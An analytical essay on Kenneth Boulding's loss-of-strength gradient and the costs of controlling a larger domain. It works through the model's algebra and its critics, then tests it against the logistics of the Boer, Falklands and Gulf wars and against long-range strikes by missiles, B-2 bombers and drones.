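# The loss-of-strength gradient and the cost of controlling a larger domain

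## Boulding's model and four costs of a larger domain

The loss-of-strength gradient is the amount of usable strength a power loses for each unit of distance from its home base. Kenneth Boulding, an English-born economist at the University of Michigan, set out the idea in *Conflict and Defense* (1962), a book that applies economic theory to arms races and war. An army is weaker a thousand kilometres from home because travel and supply use up part of the resources it could have used for fighting. Other writers have made a second claim, more about government than war, that a controller needs more resources to get its decisions carried out as it takes on more people, more layers of command and more conflicting wishes. Both claims are about size, but they describe separate effects, since a faster ship or a telegraph line changes only one of them.

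### Two powers on a line

Boulding took the model from price theory. *Michigan. Account of lecture on economic and sociological theory. Boulding, 1961*, on the site Economics in the Rear-view Mirror, reproduces a Michigan student newspaper's report of a lecture he gave in March 1961. Boulding described two firms that sell an identical product in different places. Transport costs rise with the buyer's distance from the firm, so there is a boundary between the firms where buyers are equally likely to choose either one. When firm A cuts its price, the boundary moves toward firm B, and the price cutting continues until one firm can cut no further. Boulding said an arms race is analogous, with home strength (what a power can bring to bear at its own base) in place of a low price.

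Now put two countries on a line, s kilometres apart. Call their home strengths hA and hB, and suppose that each loses c units of strength per kilometre. At a point x kilometres from A:

A's strength = hA − cx

B's strength = hB − c(s − x)

The two are equal where

x = s/2 + (hA − hB)/(2c)

The first term is the midpoint. The second is the extra ground that the stronger side gains. B can hold out at home as long as A arrives there weaker than B is, which means hA − cs < hB, or

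hA − hB < cs

The product cs is the protection that distance gives B. Boulding called a country that passes this test unconditionally viable. A country that fails it survives only while the stronger power holds back.

If hA = 100, hB = 60, s = 1,000 km and c = 0.05 per km, the boundary lies 500 + 400 = 900 km from A, where each side has 55 units of strength. A would reach B's home with 50 units against B's 60, so B survives, though it keeps only a tenth of the line between them. If the gradient is halved to 0.025, A arrives with 75 units, enough to defeat B even though neither country's home strength has changed.

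| Gradient c (per km) | Boundary (km from A) | A's strength at B's home | B's strength at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 700 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 900 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.04 | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.025 | none: A is stronger everywhere | 75 | 60 |

One might expect cheaper movement to help both sides alike, since both can now reach farther. It does so only if they are equal at home, in which case the boundary stays at the midpoint whatever c is. Otherwise a flatter gradient helps whichever side is stronger at home, and as c approaches zero a lead of a single unit is enough to dominate the whole line. (Boulding himself later thought that missiles and easier transport had weakened the gradient.)

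B's survival at home depends on A's gradient, not on B's own. If only A halves its gradient, B falls as before. If only B does, the boundary moves from 900 km back to about 867 km, a small gain for B.

In *Risk Distance*, Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016) redraw Boulding's diagram on a globe, with the two powers at opposite poles. The line of equal strength becomes a parallel, and the weaker power, B, keeps a cap around its pole. A boundary nine-tenths of the way from A's pole to B's leaves B about 2.4 percent of the surface, whereas on a straight line it would leave B a tenth of the length. They also write that B could move the point of equality toward A even after A had added more strength than B. With straight lines and fixed slopes this cannot happen, because the two strengths enter the formula only as the difference hA − hB. B would have to change a slope as well.

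### Bases, harbours and other breaks in the line

The other solution is to change where the line starts by using a forward base, a position far from home from which a power can use force without crossing the whole distance each time. This was the use Boulding had in mind. According to Demarest and colleagues, he thought the United States would gain more by stationing forces in Europe than by adding to its total strength, especially its nuclear weapons, though he allowed for exceptions.

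At the earlier gradient of 0.05, B survives when A attacks from home. Suppose instead that A moves 75 of its 100 units to a base 800 km out, and that this force loses strength only with distance from the base. It reaches B's home with 75 − 10 = 65 units against B's 60. A would need a home strength of 115 to deliver 65 units from its own soil. The 25 units left behind are enough for defence, since B could bring only 10 that far.

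This overstates the value of the base, because its garrison also needs supplies. Demarest and colleagues estimate that an American soldier's lunch in Arghandab, in southern Afghanistan, might have cost taxpayers around $130. According to a rumour in their office, $20 of that reached the Taliban along the supply road from Karachi, while a Taliban fighter's own lunch cost perhaps $10. They admit that they have no source, so the figures are weak evidence, but money spent on a long supply line may help fund the enemy too. Beaumont (2018), in *The furthest the weakest how logistics creates national power*, describes a choice between two expenses: keeping troops forward, where they are easier to sustain, or paying for an expeditionary force that can deploy and supply itself from home. Beaumont, a serving Australian army officer, adds that the relative power a country can generate against an adversary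 in a given period matters more than the size of its distant force, which makes strength a rate, closer to tons per day than to a number of divisions.

If strength is seen as a rate, it may not fall in a straight line with distance. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the straight-line view during the Vietnam War, in reply to the diplomat George Kennan, who had said that a nation's power declines in proportion to distance. In *Strength, Interest and New Technologies* (1968), Wohlstetter drew on logistics studies of Korea and of several places where a non-nuclear war might break out. In these studies each side could haul far more over the long distance than it could move inside the theatre, where ports, roads, railways, terrain and climate set the limit. The United States could lift four times as much to the border between Thailand and Laos from 8,500 miles away as China could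 from 450. It might land 200,000 tons a day at Calcutta, but forces fighting in the Himalayas would receive supplies at a rate better counted in single tons. If Korea had been 2,000 miles farther away, the annual cost of the American war there would have risen by less than 0.3 percent.

These figures are for steady supply by a country rich in ships and aircraft, and they measure tonnage and money rather than success in war. Wohlstetter conceded this about revolutionary wars, which he thought the United States might fight badly almost anywhere. But the figures do weaken the assumption that c is constant. For such a country, strength stays nearly level across the ocean and drops sharply at the quay, so bad harbours protect B more than distance does.

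Boulding could reply by measuring distance in transport costs. Schelling (1963) pointed out in *War Without Pain, and Other Models*, a review of Boulding's book, that this removes the gradient as a separate quantity and gives essentially the model that Quincy Wright had published in *A Study of War* in 1942. The change is legitimate, but "distance" then has to include harbours, roads and politics. Demarest and colleagues note, for example, that a bombing raid on Libya from Britain becomes a longer trip if France refuses the right to fly over. Until somebody measures all these factors independently of who won, the model can fit nearly any outcome.

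Schelling, an economist who worked on bargaining and deterrence, had other objections. A model of two countries on a line probably cannot explain how the Americans won independence in their Revolutionary War, because the explanation requires third parties. The model also contains no uncertainty. Clausewitz had warned that an offensive that loses momentum in enemy territory ends in a reversal, but in Boulding's diagram it stops at a frontier. A power can also be stronger at the point of contact and still withdraw. At St. Jacob-en-Birs in 1444, a Swiss force outnumbered fifteen to one attacked the Dauphin's invading army and killed twice its own number before dying to the last man. The Dauphin judged the losses too high and withdrew. So when hA − hB > cs, A could win at B's home but might not want to.

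### Four costs under one word

Boulding thought that longer-range weapons would be harder to control, because it is harder to know whether a shot has landed and to correct the next one. Schelling answered that distance had little effect on control and quoted an account of the Battle of the Marne in 1914. During the decisive days, the German headquarters had almost entirely lost touch with its units and could send them only fragments of instructions. The order to retreat came from a lieutenant colonel of the General Staff, whom headquarters had given full powers and sent to the front to see what was happening.

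The German army had already covered the ground, but headquarters lacked news, so it handed the decision to somebody else. Boulding's model of two powers on a line includes neither the lack of news nor the delegation. It also leaves out the wishes of the people who live along the line, which start to matter once the fighting stops and the winner wants to govern. A domain is the territory, people or units that one controller tries to govern, and at least four costs rise as it grows.

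*Moving force* is the cost Boulding modelled. It depends on distance, terrain, and the weight of what has to move.

*Delay of information* also grows with distance, but it depends on how fast messages travel. If a courier covers 100 km a day, news from the 900 km boundary in the worked example takes nine days to reach A, and A's reply reaches the boundary on the eighteenth day, when the situation may have changed. A faster signal can cut the delay to minutes without improving the transport of supplies. Wohlstetter expected communications satellites to allow much more detailed central direction of distant wars, and this could happen even if ships still had to queue to unload.

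*Losses through delegation* depend more on the number of people being directed than on distance. One superior can direct only a limited number of subordinates, called the span of control. With a span of ten, a chief needs three layers to reach a thousand people and six to reach a million. Officials at each layer have their own aims, and the chief cannot see all they do, so it is hard to get them to serve the chief's aims. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A standard example is a tax collector who pockets part of the take. Honest officials cause losses too, because orders become less clear as they are passed down and because people on the spot know things they cannot easily write down for the centre. The share of a superior's intention lost at each layer is called control loss. A perfect telephone line to every official would reduce only some of these losses, because officials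 could still be dishonest and the chief would still have limited time to listen.

*Disagreement among the governed* would remain even if moving troops cost nothing, news arrived at once and every official obeyed. If two provinces want opposite laws on religion or land, a single law will anger one of them, and the ruler will have to police it, grant it exemptions or face a revolt. A larger population need not disagree more, since a million people can want the same thing, but a larger territory usually contains more variety in what people want. Wohlstetter's example was Cuba, a small country close to the United States and thoroughly hostile to it. American military strength declines negligibly over so short a distance, yet it did not give the United States political authority there. He made the same point about allies, and thought Charles de Gaulle had never been very obedient to Washington.

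Reducing one of these costs can raise another. A forward base makes it cheaper to move force, but it creates a principal-agent problem, because the ruler must rely on a commander far from the capital who has troops, money and his own views.

### Total cost and cost per head

A large domain costs more to control than a small one under almost any assumptions, and that alone sets no limit on growth, because a large domain also yields more. The question is what happens to cost per head. A convenient form is

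total control cost = k × N^b

where N is the size of the domain, here its number of people, k is the general level of cost and b is the cost exponent. Dividing by N gives a cost per head of k × N^(b − 1). It rises with size only if b exceeds 1. When a domain grows tenfold, an exponent of 1.2 raises the total about 15.8 times and the cost per head by 58 percent. With an exponent of 0.8 the total still rises 6.3 times, but each person costs 37 percent less.

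Boulding's gradient implies an exponent b of 1.5 if people are spread evenly over a flat disc and the cost of reaching each of them from the centre is proportional to distance. The number of people, N, grows with the square of the radius and the average distance grows with the radius, so the total cost grows with the cube of the radius, or as N^1.5. Better lorries that halve the cost per unit of distance, c, also halve the coefficient k but leave b at 1.5. A network of self-sufficient bases, each serving a district of fixed size, lowers b to 1 because the average distance no longer grows with the domain. If Wohlstetter is right that nearly all the cost arises at the local end, b for moving force is already close to 1.

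If each superior oversees ten people, delegation requires 111 superiors for a thousand workers and 111,111 for a million. Both are about 11 percent of the number of workers, so the wage bill for supervision grows in proportion to the workforce and b is 1. Delegation can raise b above 1 only through the extra layers and the problems that arise in them. If all N people must instead settle matters with one another directly, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs and b is close to 2.

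To see why it matters whether k or b falls, suppose that each person yields a fixed revenue v. The domain breaks even where cost per head equals v:

N = (v/k)^(1/(b − 1))

With b = 2, halving k doubles the largest domain that pays for itself. With b = 1.5 it quadruples it, and with b = 1.2 it multiplies it by 32. A fall in k never removes the limit, but when b is only a little above 1, it can push the limit out so far that a ruler would hardly notice it. Once b is 1 or less, rising cost per head no longer sets a limit. The fixed v is a simplification that probably understates the gains from size. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* extends Boulding's gradient by adding economies of scale in the production of violence, so a larger power gets more force for its money.

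The four costs need not share one exponent. If their exponents differ, the cost with the largest one eventually dominates the total as N grows. A technology could then reduce the costs of force, messages and supervision to almost nothing, and the size of the domain would still be limited if the cost of disagreement rose faster than the population.

This bears on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, whether that agency is a government, a ruler or a machine. A flat gradient helps a leading power become a singleton, because it has to outmatch its rivals at their own homes. To remain one, it has to govern everybody at a cost it can bear. Any province that wants to leave is a new B with its own home strength, and the commander of the garrison there may have begun to sympathise with it.

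## Sending armies overseas in the Boer, Falklands and Gulf wars

In 2004 the Pentagon planned to close 35 percent of its overseas bases. President George W. Bush and others thought keeping troops near a possible war had become less important. K. Webb of the University of Reading disagreed in *The Continued Importance of Geographic Distance and Boulding's Loss of Strength Gradient* (2007), defending the gradient with three campaigns in which a rich country fought thousands of miles from home. Webb also gave two reasons why distance would remain important: war is competitive, so rivals improve their own transport and defences, and no country remains a great power for ever.

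Each campaign involved several journeys. In *Moving the Force*, a study of Gulf War transport, the American army officer Conrad (1994) calls the journey from home to the theatre of war strategic movement. Operational movement takes men and supplies from the port towards the front, and tactical movement shifts them around the battlefield. An army usually has far less transport for tactical movement than for operational movement.

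### South Africa: steamships and a single track

Cape Town is nearly 7,000 miles from Southampton by sea. When the Boer War began in October 1899, Britain had fewer than 30,000 soldiers in South Africa, and the two Boer republics could immediately field more. A British army corps of about 47,000 began to sail on 20 October. Although most of it had landed by early December, the Boers beat the British in three battles within a week in the middle of that month. The British lost mainly because they attacked well-armed riflemen who knew the ground.

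Britain responded by sending many more men. Over the whole war, nearly 400,000 soldiers came from outside South Africa and about 50,000 more joined locally, against fewer than 90,000 Boers. Britain could land so many because it already owned the ports of Cape Town, Port Elizabeth, East London and Durban, and the colonial railways that ran inland from them. A power without these colonies would have had to capture a harbour first.

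The railways were the bottleneck in the route. Pretoria, the Transvaal's capital, lay about 1,000 miles from Cape Town along a single track, and the retreating Boers blew up the bridges. Lord Roberts, the British commander, captured Bloemfontein on 13 March 1900 and stayed there until early May, while his army repaired the line, collected supplies and horses, and suffered an outbreak of typhoid. Away from the railway, the army relied on animals for transport. It used more than half a million horses, and about two thirds of them died, many because they went to work soon after a long voyage with too little fodder. The sea crossing therefore did weaken the army a little, in a way that freight costs would not reflect.

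Roberts took Pretoria in June 1900, but the war lasted almost two more years because the Boers turned to guerrilla raids. The British built some 8,000 blockhouses to contain them. This fits Wohlstetter's objection to Boulding in *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* (1968) that strength has many components, and two countries may be equal in different components at different places. Britain was strong enough in the Transvaal to capture the capital, but for a long time it could not stop the raids around it.

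### The Falklands: a landing without a port

The Falkland Islands are about 8,000 miles from Britain and 400 from the Argentine mainland. Argentina invaded on 2 April 1982. The first large British ships sailed three days later, troops landed at San Carlos on 21 May, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. Britain sent about 28,000 people, including the crews of more than 100 ships, but only about 10,000 of them fought on land.

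In the Falklands War, merchant ships carried about 100,000 tons of freight. Aircraft moved about 7,000 tons, nearly all of it only as far as Ascension Island, a British possession about halfway down the Atlantic, where ships took over. Even the flights to Ascension depended on an American-run airfield and American fuel. The island was a forward base in Boulding's sense, but it was still more than 3,000 miles from the fighting. The British used it to sort badly loaded cargo, fly in people and urgent stores, and refuel aircraft, but it did not give them a port in the Falklands.

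The British had no harbour, railway or friendly government on the islands until they won. They unloaded onto beaches and planned to use heavy helicopters for the short journey from there to Port Stanley. On 25 May, after most of these helicopters had travelled 8,000 miles by sea, an Argentine missile hit the container ship carrying them, the *Atlantic Conveyor*, and three of its four Chinooks burned. Many of the troops then walked about 50 miles across wet moorland towards the town.

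Argentina was closer to the islands than Britain, but it did not get the full benefit of being close, and it too had trouble supplying its forces. Its aircraft flew near the limit of their range, which left them little time over the islands, and British submarines kept its main warships near the coast. Its garrison held the only town and airfield and outnumbered the British troops who landed, but many of its soldiers were short of food and training.

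### The Gulf: what crossed the ocean

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and American troops began to reach Saudi Arabia, well over 8,000 miles away, within a week. Conrad quotes the army's chief of logistics, who compared the operation to moving everyone in Atlanta, and everything there that could be moved, to Saudi Arabia. US Transportation Command, which ran the deployment, moved about 500,000 people, 3.6 million tons of dry cargo and 6.1 million tons of fuel. Nearly all the people flew, but ships carried 94.4 percent of the cargo by weight and aircraft carried the rest.

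These shares agree with the tonnages, but they depend on how much of the fuel is counted. Aircraft carried about 543,000 tons, or 5.6 percent of the 9.7 million tons moved, including fuel. Without fuel, aircraft carried 15.1 percent of the cargo and ships carried 84.9 percent. About three quarters of the fuel travelled only within Southwest Asia. Excluding only that fuel leaves about 5.1 million tons that came from outside the region, and aircraft carried a little over a tenth of it.

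Fuel from the region came to about 4.6 million tons, nearly half of everything the command moved. Shipping it from outside the region would have almost doubled the load the Americans had to carry across the ocean. Saudi Arabia also had large modern ports at Dammam and Jubail, and supplied water, food, buildings and lorries. A war 8,000 miles away is much easier to supply when there are oil refineries and deep harbours nearby.

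According to Conrad, the first two fast cargo ships still took three weeks after the alert to reach Saudi Arabia, and they carried more than all the aircraft had delivered by then. Until they arrived, the force depended heavily on ships that the Marines and the Army had loaded with equipment before the crisis and stationed abroad. Conrad thought these ships rescued the deployment. He also thought a shortage of transport was the main limit on the campaign, since commanders had to keep adjusting their plans to it. The coalition started its ground attack on 24 February 1991, more than six months after the invasion. Iraq had not seriously attacked the ports during the build-up, and Conrad warned that a later enemy might learn from this.

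| | Boer War | Falklands War | Gulf War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from home | nearly 7,000 miles | about 8,000 miles | over 8,000 miles |
| People sent | nearly 400,000 over the war | about 28,000, with ships' crews | about 500,000 |
| Time to build up | about 8 weeks to land the first army corps | 7 weeks from invasion to landing | over 6 months from invasion to ground attack |
| Crossing | all by sea | nearly all freight by sea | 94.4% of cargo by sea; most people by air |
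| Local help | British-owned ports and single-track railways | none until victory | modern ports, fuel, water and lorries |

Ships became much faster and larger between 1899 and 1990, but assembling an army overseas did not take less time. The comparison is rough because the Gulf War coalition was assembling a far larger force than the first army corps Britain sent to the Boer War. Armies had also become heavier. The Gulf deployment moved about seven tons of dry cargo per person, much of it armour and ammunition that an infantryman of 1899 would not have had.

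### Why extra miles cost so little

None of this yet answers Wohlstetter's argument that distance adds little to the cost of a war. He estimated that 2,000 miles of distance accounted for under 0.3 percent of the Korean War's annual cost. At that rate, the Pacific crossing of roughly 6,000 miles accounted for less than 1 percent, and most of the rest would have remained if Korea had been next to California.

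Although Wohlstetter was arguing with people who blamed distance for American difficulties in Vietnam, his two essays of 1968 give no transport figures for that war. The nearest case is the border between Thailand and Laos, where the United States could deliver more than China despite starting much farther away. Boulding could have explained this by assuming that the United States was much stronger at home. But Wohlstetter also plotted each side's capacity against distance, for this border and for the Himalayas, and the curves were neither straight nor continuous, which is harder for Boulding to explain. In the Himalayan chart, the capacity that remained near the fighting was so small that Wohlstetter had to enlarge that part twice.

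Suppose an army needs 10,000 tons of supplies a day, each ship carries 10,000 tons and sails 600 km a day, and loading and unloading take 10 days per round trip. If the war is 9,000 km away, a round trip takes 30 + 10 = 40 days, so the army needs 40 ships. At 12,000 km it needs 50. A third more distance requires only a quarter more ships, and ships are a small part of the cost of a war. But the slowest stage limits the whole supply line. If the port can unload only 5,000 tons a day, the army gets only 5,000 tons a day, no matter how many ships are waiting outside.

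Later wars give his argument some support. *Back to Basics*, a paper on British strategy after Afghanistan, quotes Major General Jeff Mason, who said that a logistician could not have chosen a worse place to fight. Mason mentioned overall distance, but he complained mainly that Afghanistan was land-locked, far from a port and short of usable roads and facilities. The Gulf is roughly as far from Britain by air, but it was much easier to supply.

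Wohlstetter's argument is weak on time, since his main figures leave out the first build-up. He added that including it would not change his conclusions "where stocks are accumulated in advance in a potential trouble area", but this assumes that the distant power already has a forward store, which is much of what Webb wanted to defend. In the example above, the extra 3,000 km delays the first cargo by five days, and each later change to the order also takes five days longer to reach the front by ship. The delay may cost little money, but it could still lose a war that the enemy needs only a week to win.

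Korea in 1950 came close to this. According to an article on airlift from the U.S. Naval Institute, more than 55 days passed before the first division arrived from the United States. American forces already in the theatre went in first, and the North Koreans squeezed them into a small area around the port of Pusan until the landing at Inchon relieved them. The crossing that Wohlstetter priced at almost nothing might have been too slow if those forces had not been there. (The American army's later target, which Conrad reports, was to have a brigade on the ground in 4 days, a light division in 12, two heavy divisions in 30 and a corps of five divisions in 75.)

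The cost of distance also matters more for some kinds of force, such as bombers, than for supplies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* quotes an argument, apparently by Wohlstetter, that overseas bases are worth more in a limited conventional war than in deterring a nuclear attack. Bombers in such a war have to fly repeatedly with small loads, which would cost enormously more from home than from a nearby base. A ship can carry a month of supplies in one crossing, but a bomber crew has to repeat the whole journey for every load of bombs.

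### Rivals, decline and the value of a base

Webb's point about competition is right about the total cost of fighting far away, but less convincing as a defence of a cost per kilometre. Argentina's missiles made the sea around the Falklands dangerous, but not the thousands of miles of ocean to the north. The Boers' modern rifles meant that Britain had to send more soldiers, and so make more voyages, but they didn't change the cost of each voyage. A rival that improves its weapons adds most to the cost of the last part of the journey, where those weapons can reach.

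Beaumont describes how Western countries closed many bases abroad after the Cold War, and how their expeditionary forces had striking successes from 1991. Other powers then acquired weapons meant to keep ships and aircraft out of a region. Distance became important again to military planners, because a transport plane might now have to cross the last few hundred miles under fire.

In the 1950s Wohlstetter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation compared ways of basing American bombers so that they could strike back after a nuclear attack. Wohlstetter reported that if nobody attacked the bases, the cost of bomber operations rose at an increasing rate with distance. Under a moderate enemy attack, the cheapest system kept the bombers in the United States and refuelled them at ground stations on the way. Bombers operating from advanced overseas bases cost about 50 percent more for the same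 performance, and those at bases an intermediate distance away cost nearly three times as much. A stronger attack raised the cost of the advanced bases further. These figures apply to one generation of nuclear bombers, and an army needs different things from a base. They do show that a base can be too close to the enemy, a risk missing from Boulding's line, on which only distance weakens a force.

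Webb's cases illustrate the other reason, that great powers decline, reasonably well. Britain had the largest merchant fleet in the world in 1899 and sent nearly 400,000 soldiers to South Africa. In 1982 it requisitioned liners and container ships to send a far smaller force, and depended on American help at Ascension. The two wars do not measure the decline, because the Falklands did not require 400,000 men. But the change limits how far Wohlstetter's result applies. Long-haul transport is cheap for a country that has more ships and aircraft than the ports and airfields at the destination can handle. A poorer country may run out of ships before it reaches the port's capacity, and then every extra mile reduces what its army receives.

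Decline is a loss of home strength, though, and it would also hurt a country that fought next door. It gives a country a reason to keep its overseas bases but may make them harder to keep. Webb concluded that the United States could not withdraw its forward forces and expect to keep the same reach permanently, which seems right if a country that gives up a base finds it hard to get back. But a declining power may struggle to pay for its bases, and the host may ask it to leave. American planners in the early 1950s had base rights in two dozen or more countries, and Wohlstetter recalled that they could safely expect to lose some of them within the decade but not most. In 1990 the United States could use Saudi ports only because the Saudi government agreed to let its troops in.

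A base may be worth keeping even if transport by ship and aircraft cost nothing. Jonathan Stevenson, in a book on the American network of overseas bases, argues that they reassure allies who might otherwise doubt American promises, and that forces in the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific should stay. An ally that sees troops on its own soil does not have to guess how long reinforcements would take.

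The financial cost of a distant war for a rich power depends much more on ports and terrain than on distance, while the size of the force it must send depends on the opponent's local strength. Distance matters mainly because it causes delay, especially in the first weeks, when a nearby enemy may be able to win before help arrives. On Boulding's diagram, a rich power's line would need a second sharp drop after the one at the harbour, at the point where its forces come within range of the enemy's weapons. A poorer power's line would be steeper from the start.

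## Missiles, bombers and drones that strike from far away

A missile needs no harbour or supplies at its destination. Boulding (1965), in *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century*, argued that longer-ranged weapons and cheaper transport for armies had together ended the protection that distance used to give. He still believed in the gradient, but only "beyond a certain point", which he thought had moved very far out.

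Boulding held this opinion before he wrote the later book. In the 1961 lecture "Economics in the Rear-view Mirror", he said that national defence as a social system had ended in 1945. So when he published the gradient in 1962, he apparently believed that it described a world that no longer existed.

### Two kinds of range

Boulding distinguished the range of an army from the range of its weapons. Cheaper transport for an army means a smaller c in the model, which he expected to raise the minimum size of a state that can defend itself and so leave fewer such states. Longer-range weapons work differently because they let an army strike without moving. He argued that a state is secure only if it dominates a belt around its heartland as wide as the range of the enemy's weapons. Otherwise the enemy can fire from the edge of the area the state dominates and destroy the heartland without occupying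 any of it.

Call that range R. On the line between A and B, the boundary must lie more than R from B's home, which gives

hA − hB < c(s − 2R)

When the weapon range R is zero, this is the original test. In the earlier example, A and B had home strengths of 100 and 60, were 1,000 km apart, and faced a gradient of 0.05. B held only the last 100 km, so it is secure only against weapons that reach less than 100 km, while A is secure against those that reach less than 900 km. Two equal powers both lose their security once R exceeds half the distance between them. When R equals the full distance, each can hit the other's capital from its own capital.

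Boulding put the range of weapons at a few yards in the days of spears and arrows, a few hundred yards for early guns, a few miles around 1900 and a few hundred miles by the Second World War. By 1965 it was approaching 12,500 miles, half the circumference of the earth, so any further increase would be pointless. In his view, France and Germany had lost their unconditional viability by the Second World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union then lost theirs because of missiles. Everyone would have to live at everyone else's mercy, as individuals had learned to do after the invention of firearms. He hoped states would disarm for the same reason that most people had stopped carrying weapons. He also thought a world state had become possible, though not necessary.

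The argument changes the meaning of security. In the 1962 model, B was viable if A could not defeat it at home, but in 1965 B is insecure if A can do it unacceptable damage. By then, as The National Interest's *The Next Lenin* puts it, the United States had to fear an attack that could annihilate its society without first defeating its forces. It was still viable in the 1962 sense, because nobody could have landed an army in California and governed it.

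Long-range weapons help with some tasks much more than others. To destroy a target, a power only has to deliver enough explosive once. To deny an enemy the use of a place, it has to strike again whenever the enemy repairs the damage or returns, so it needs a steady supply of weapons. Ukraine used missiles and naval drones in this way to drive most of Russia's large warships out of the western Black Sea, while Russian troops continued to hold Crimea. Occupying and governing a place requires people who stay there, and they still need food and fuel brought along the same supply line.

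### Intercontinental missiles

The American Minuteman III missile carries a nuclear warhead roughly twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It can travel more than 6,000 miles in about half an hour, and an extra thousand miles adds only a few minutes. Earlier missiles had shorter ranges and needed bases closer to their targets, so the United States put some in Turkey and Italy, and the Soviet Union put some in Cuba in 1962.

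In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that replacing the Minuteman force would cost about $141 billion, including silos and command centres, or around $350 million for each of the 400 missiles on alert. The force also needs satellites and radars to warn of an attack, and some of those radars are in Greenland and Britain. Even so, distance places almost no limit on a state's ability to destroy a city with these missiles. No state has ever attacked another with a nuclear-armed missile of this kind, so any benefit so far has come from deterrence.

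Wohlstetter thought the "equalizer theory" was wrong. This was his name for the idea that a small country with nuclear weapons is as strong as a large one because a few missiles are enough to destroy Moscow. The theory's supporters assumed that an attacker would have to use many missiles to destroy each sheltered one. Some estimates of the ratio were above 60 to 1, and later ones were 5 or 3 to 1.

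Wohlstetter tested the theory on France. The first French force had 62 bombers and 12 tankers, all unsheltered, and the aircraft ready to fly stood at about ten places with no warning of a missile attack. He calculated that the Soviet Union could very probably destroy the force with about 20 early missiles. France then planned to add 30 missiles in hardened silos, or 75 according to later press reports. But newer Soviet missiles could carry ten warheads each, aimed at separate targets, and about 20 of them could destroy both the bombers and the silos with 90 percent confidence. He estimated that this attack would use about 2 percent of the Soviet strategic force.

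Better aim was the main reason. In many cases, the number of warheads needed to destroy a target rises with the square of the aiming error, but only with the two-thirds power of the target's resistance. If France made its silos eight times as resistant, the Soviet Union would need four times as many warheads, but it could cancel that increase by halving its aiming error.

He admitted that missile submarines at sea were hard to find. A large power could still attack those in port, destroy the communications that carried their orders, hunt the few at sea and build a thin missile defence to stop any remaining missiles.

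The deterrence reply is that France does not have to equal the Soviet Union, only to be too dangerous to be worth attacking. Wohlstetter's own figure leaves a one in ten chance that part of the French force survives. If the surviving weapons had an even chance of destroying a city of a million people, Moscow would face an expected loss of 50,000 lives, and a possible loss of a million, for whatever it hoped to gain by attacking France. *On the Study of War* (American Diplomacy, 1997) reports a similar argument by the historian Alex Roland, that neither superpower used its arsenal because neither was certain of winning. Roland's paper, *Technology and War* (1997), credits nuclear weapons with the dramatic fall in war casualties in the second half of the century. The superpowers are weak evidence about France, though, because both had large forces that could survive a first strike.

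An essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine, apparently also by Wohlstetter, warned that deterrence "is not automatic". It criticised people who thought the arms race meant matching the enemy's striking force and who underestimated the enemy's ability to strike first. On this view, a small force deters only with the weapons it would have left after an attack.

Wohlstetter was probably right about bombers and silos and too pessimistic about submarines. France has kept at least one missile submarine at sea since 1972, and no country is known to have a reliable way of finding it. Also in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that restricted missile defences for three decades. But a French submarine protects other countries much less than it protects France. Wohlstetter pointed out that if every nuclear power could deter every other one unconditionally, each could safely threaten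 the 130 or so countries that had no nuclear weapons.

Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control campaigner, observed that hydrogen bombs made all-out war between great powers ruinous for both sides but did not end large conventional wars. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, the military historian Martin van Creveld (2000) described how major war declined after 1945 while other forms of war grew. For those wars, states needed long-range weapons that they were willing to use.

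### Bombers from Missouri

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force its troops out of the province of Kosovo. Some of the bombs came from American B-2 bombers based in Missouri, which refuelled in the air and took about 30 hours to fly there and back. They dropped some 650 bombs in about 50 flights. Each bomb weighed around 900 kg and had a satellite-guidance kit that cost about $20,000.

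Estimates of the cost of flying a B-2 for an hour range from about $65,000 to $170,000, depending on the year and what they include. At those rates, carrying a bomb across the Atlantic added between $150,000 and $400,000 to its cost, even though precision had become cheap.

The B-2s delivered less than 3 percent of the roughly 23,000 bombs and missiles NATO used. Most of the other aircraft flew from Italy and other places within several hundred miles, and could return to their targets much sooner. NATO fought the Kosovo war mostly from these nearby bases, though people often remember it, perhaps rightly, as a war won from the air. During the bombing, Serbian forces drove several hundred thousand Albanians out of the province. Yugoslavia gave in that June, and historians still disagree about how much the bombing, the loss of Russian support and the fear of an invasion each contributed.

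The raid on Iran on 22 June 2025 came closer to a strike from home. Seven B-2s flew from the same base in Missouri, a round trip of about 37 hours, and dropped 14 bombs of 13.6 tons each on the uranium-enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. Fordow lies deep inside a mountain, and no smaller conventional bomb had much chance of reaching it. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan. At the same hourly rates, flying the seven bombers cost between $17 million and $44 million. Each aircraft had cost about $2 billion to develop and build, and the United States owned only 19.

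More than 125 American aircraft took part in the raid, including dozens of tankers and the fighters that flew ahead of the bombers. Many of them worked from bases far closer to Iran than the bombers' base in Missouri. A tanker acts as a moving forward base, but it needs an airfield too. Israel, about a thousand miles from Iran, had also spent the previous nine days destroying Iranian air defences. Without a nearby ally, the Americans would have had to do that themselves or take a much greater risk.

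The two countries' 12-day campaign largely succeeded at destroying targets from long range. It destroyed or badly damaged the plants that Iran was known to be using for enrichment, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### Lorries and long-range drones

Three weeks earlier, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones hidden in wooden cabins on lorries. The lorries parked near the bases, the cabin roofs opened by remote control, and operators in Ukraine guided the drones over the last few kilometres through Russian mobile phone networks. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine.

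Each drone carried about 3 kg of explosive and probably cost between several hundred and a few thousand dollars. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Even by the lower estimate, the damage was remarkable for such cheap weapons, though the operation took 18 months to prepare. The drones had hardly any range, so Ukraine drove them into Russia in lorries that served as a forward base. Russia could make a second attempt harder by searching lorries.

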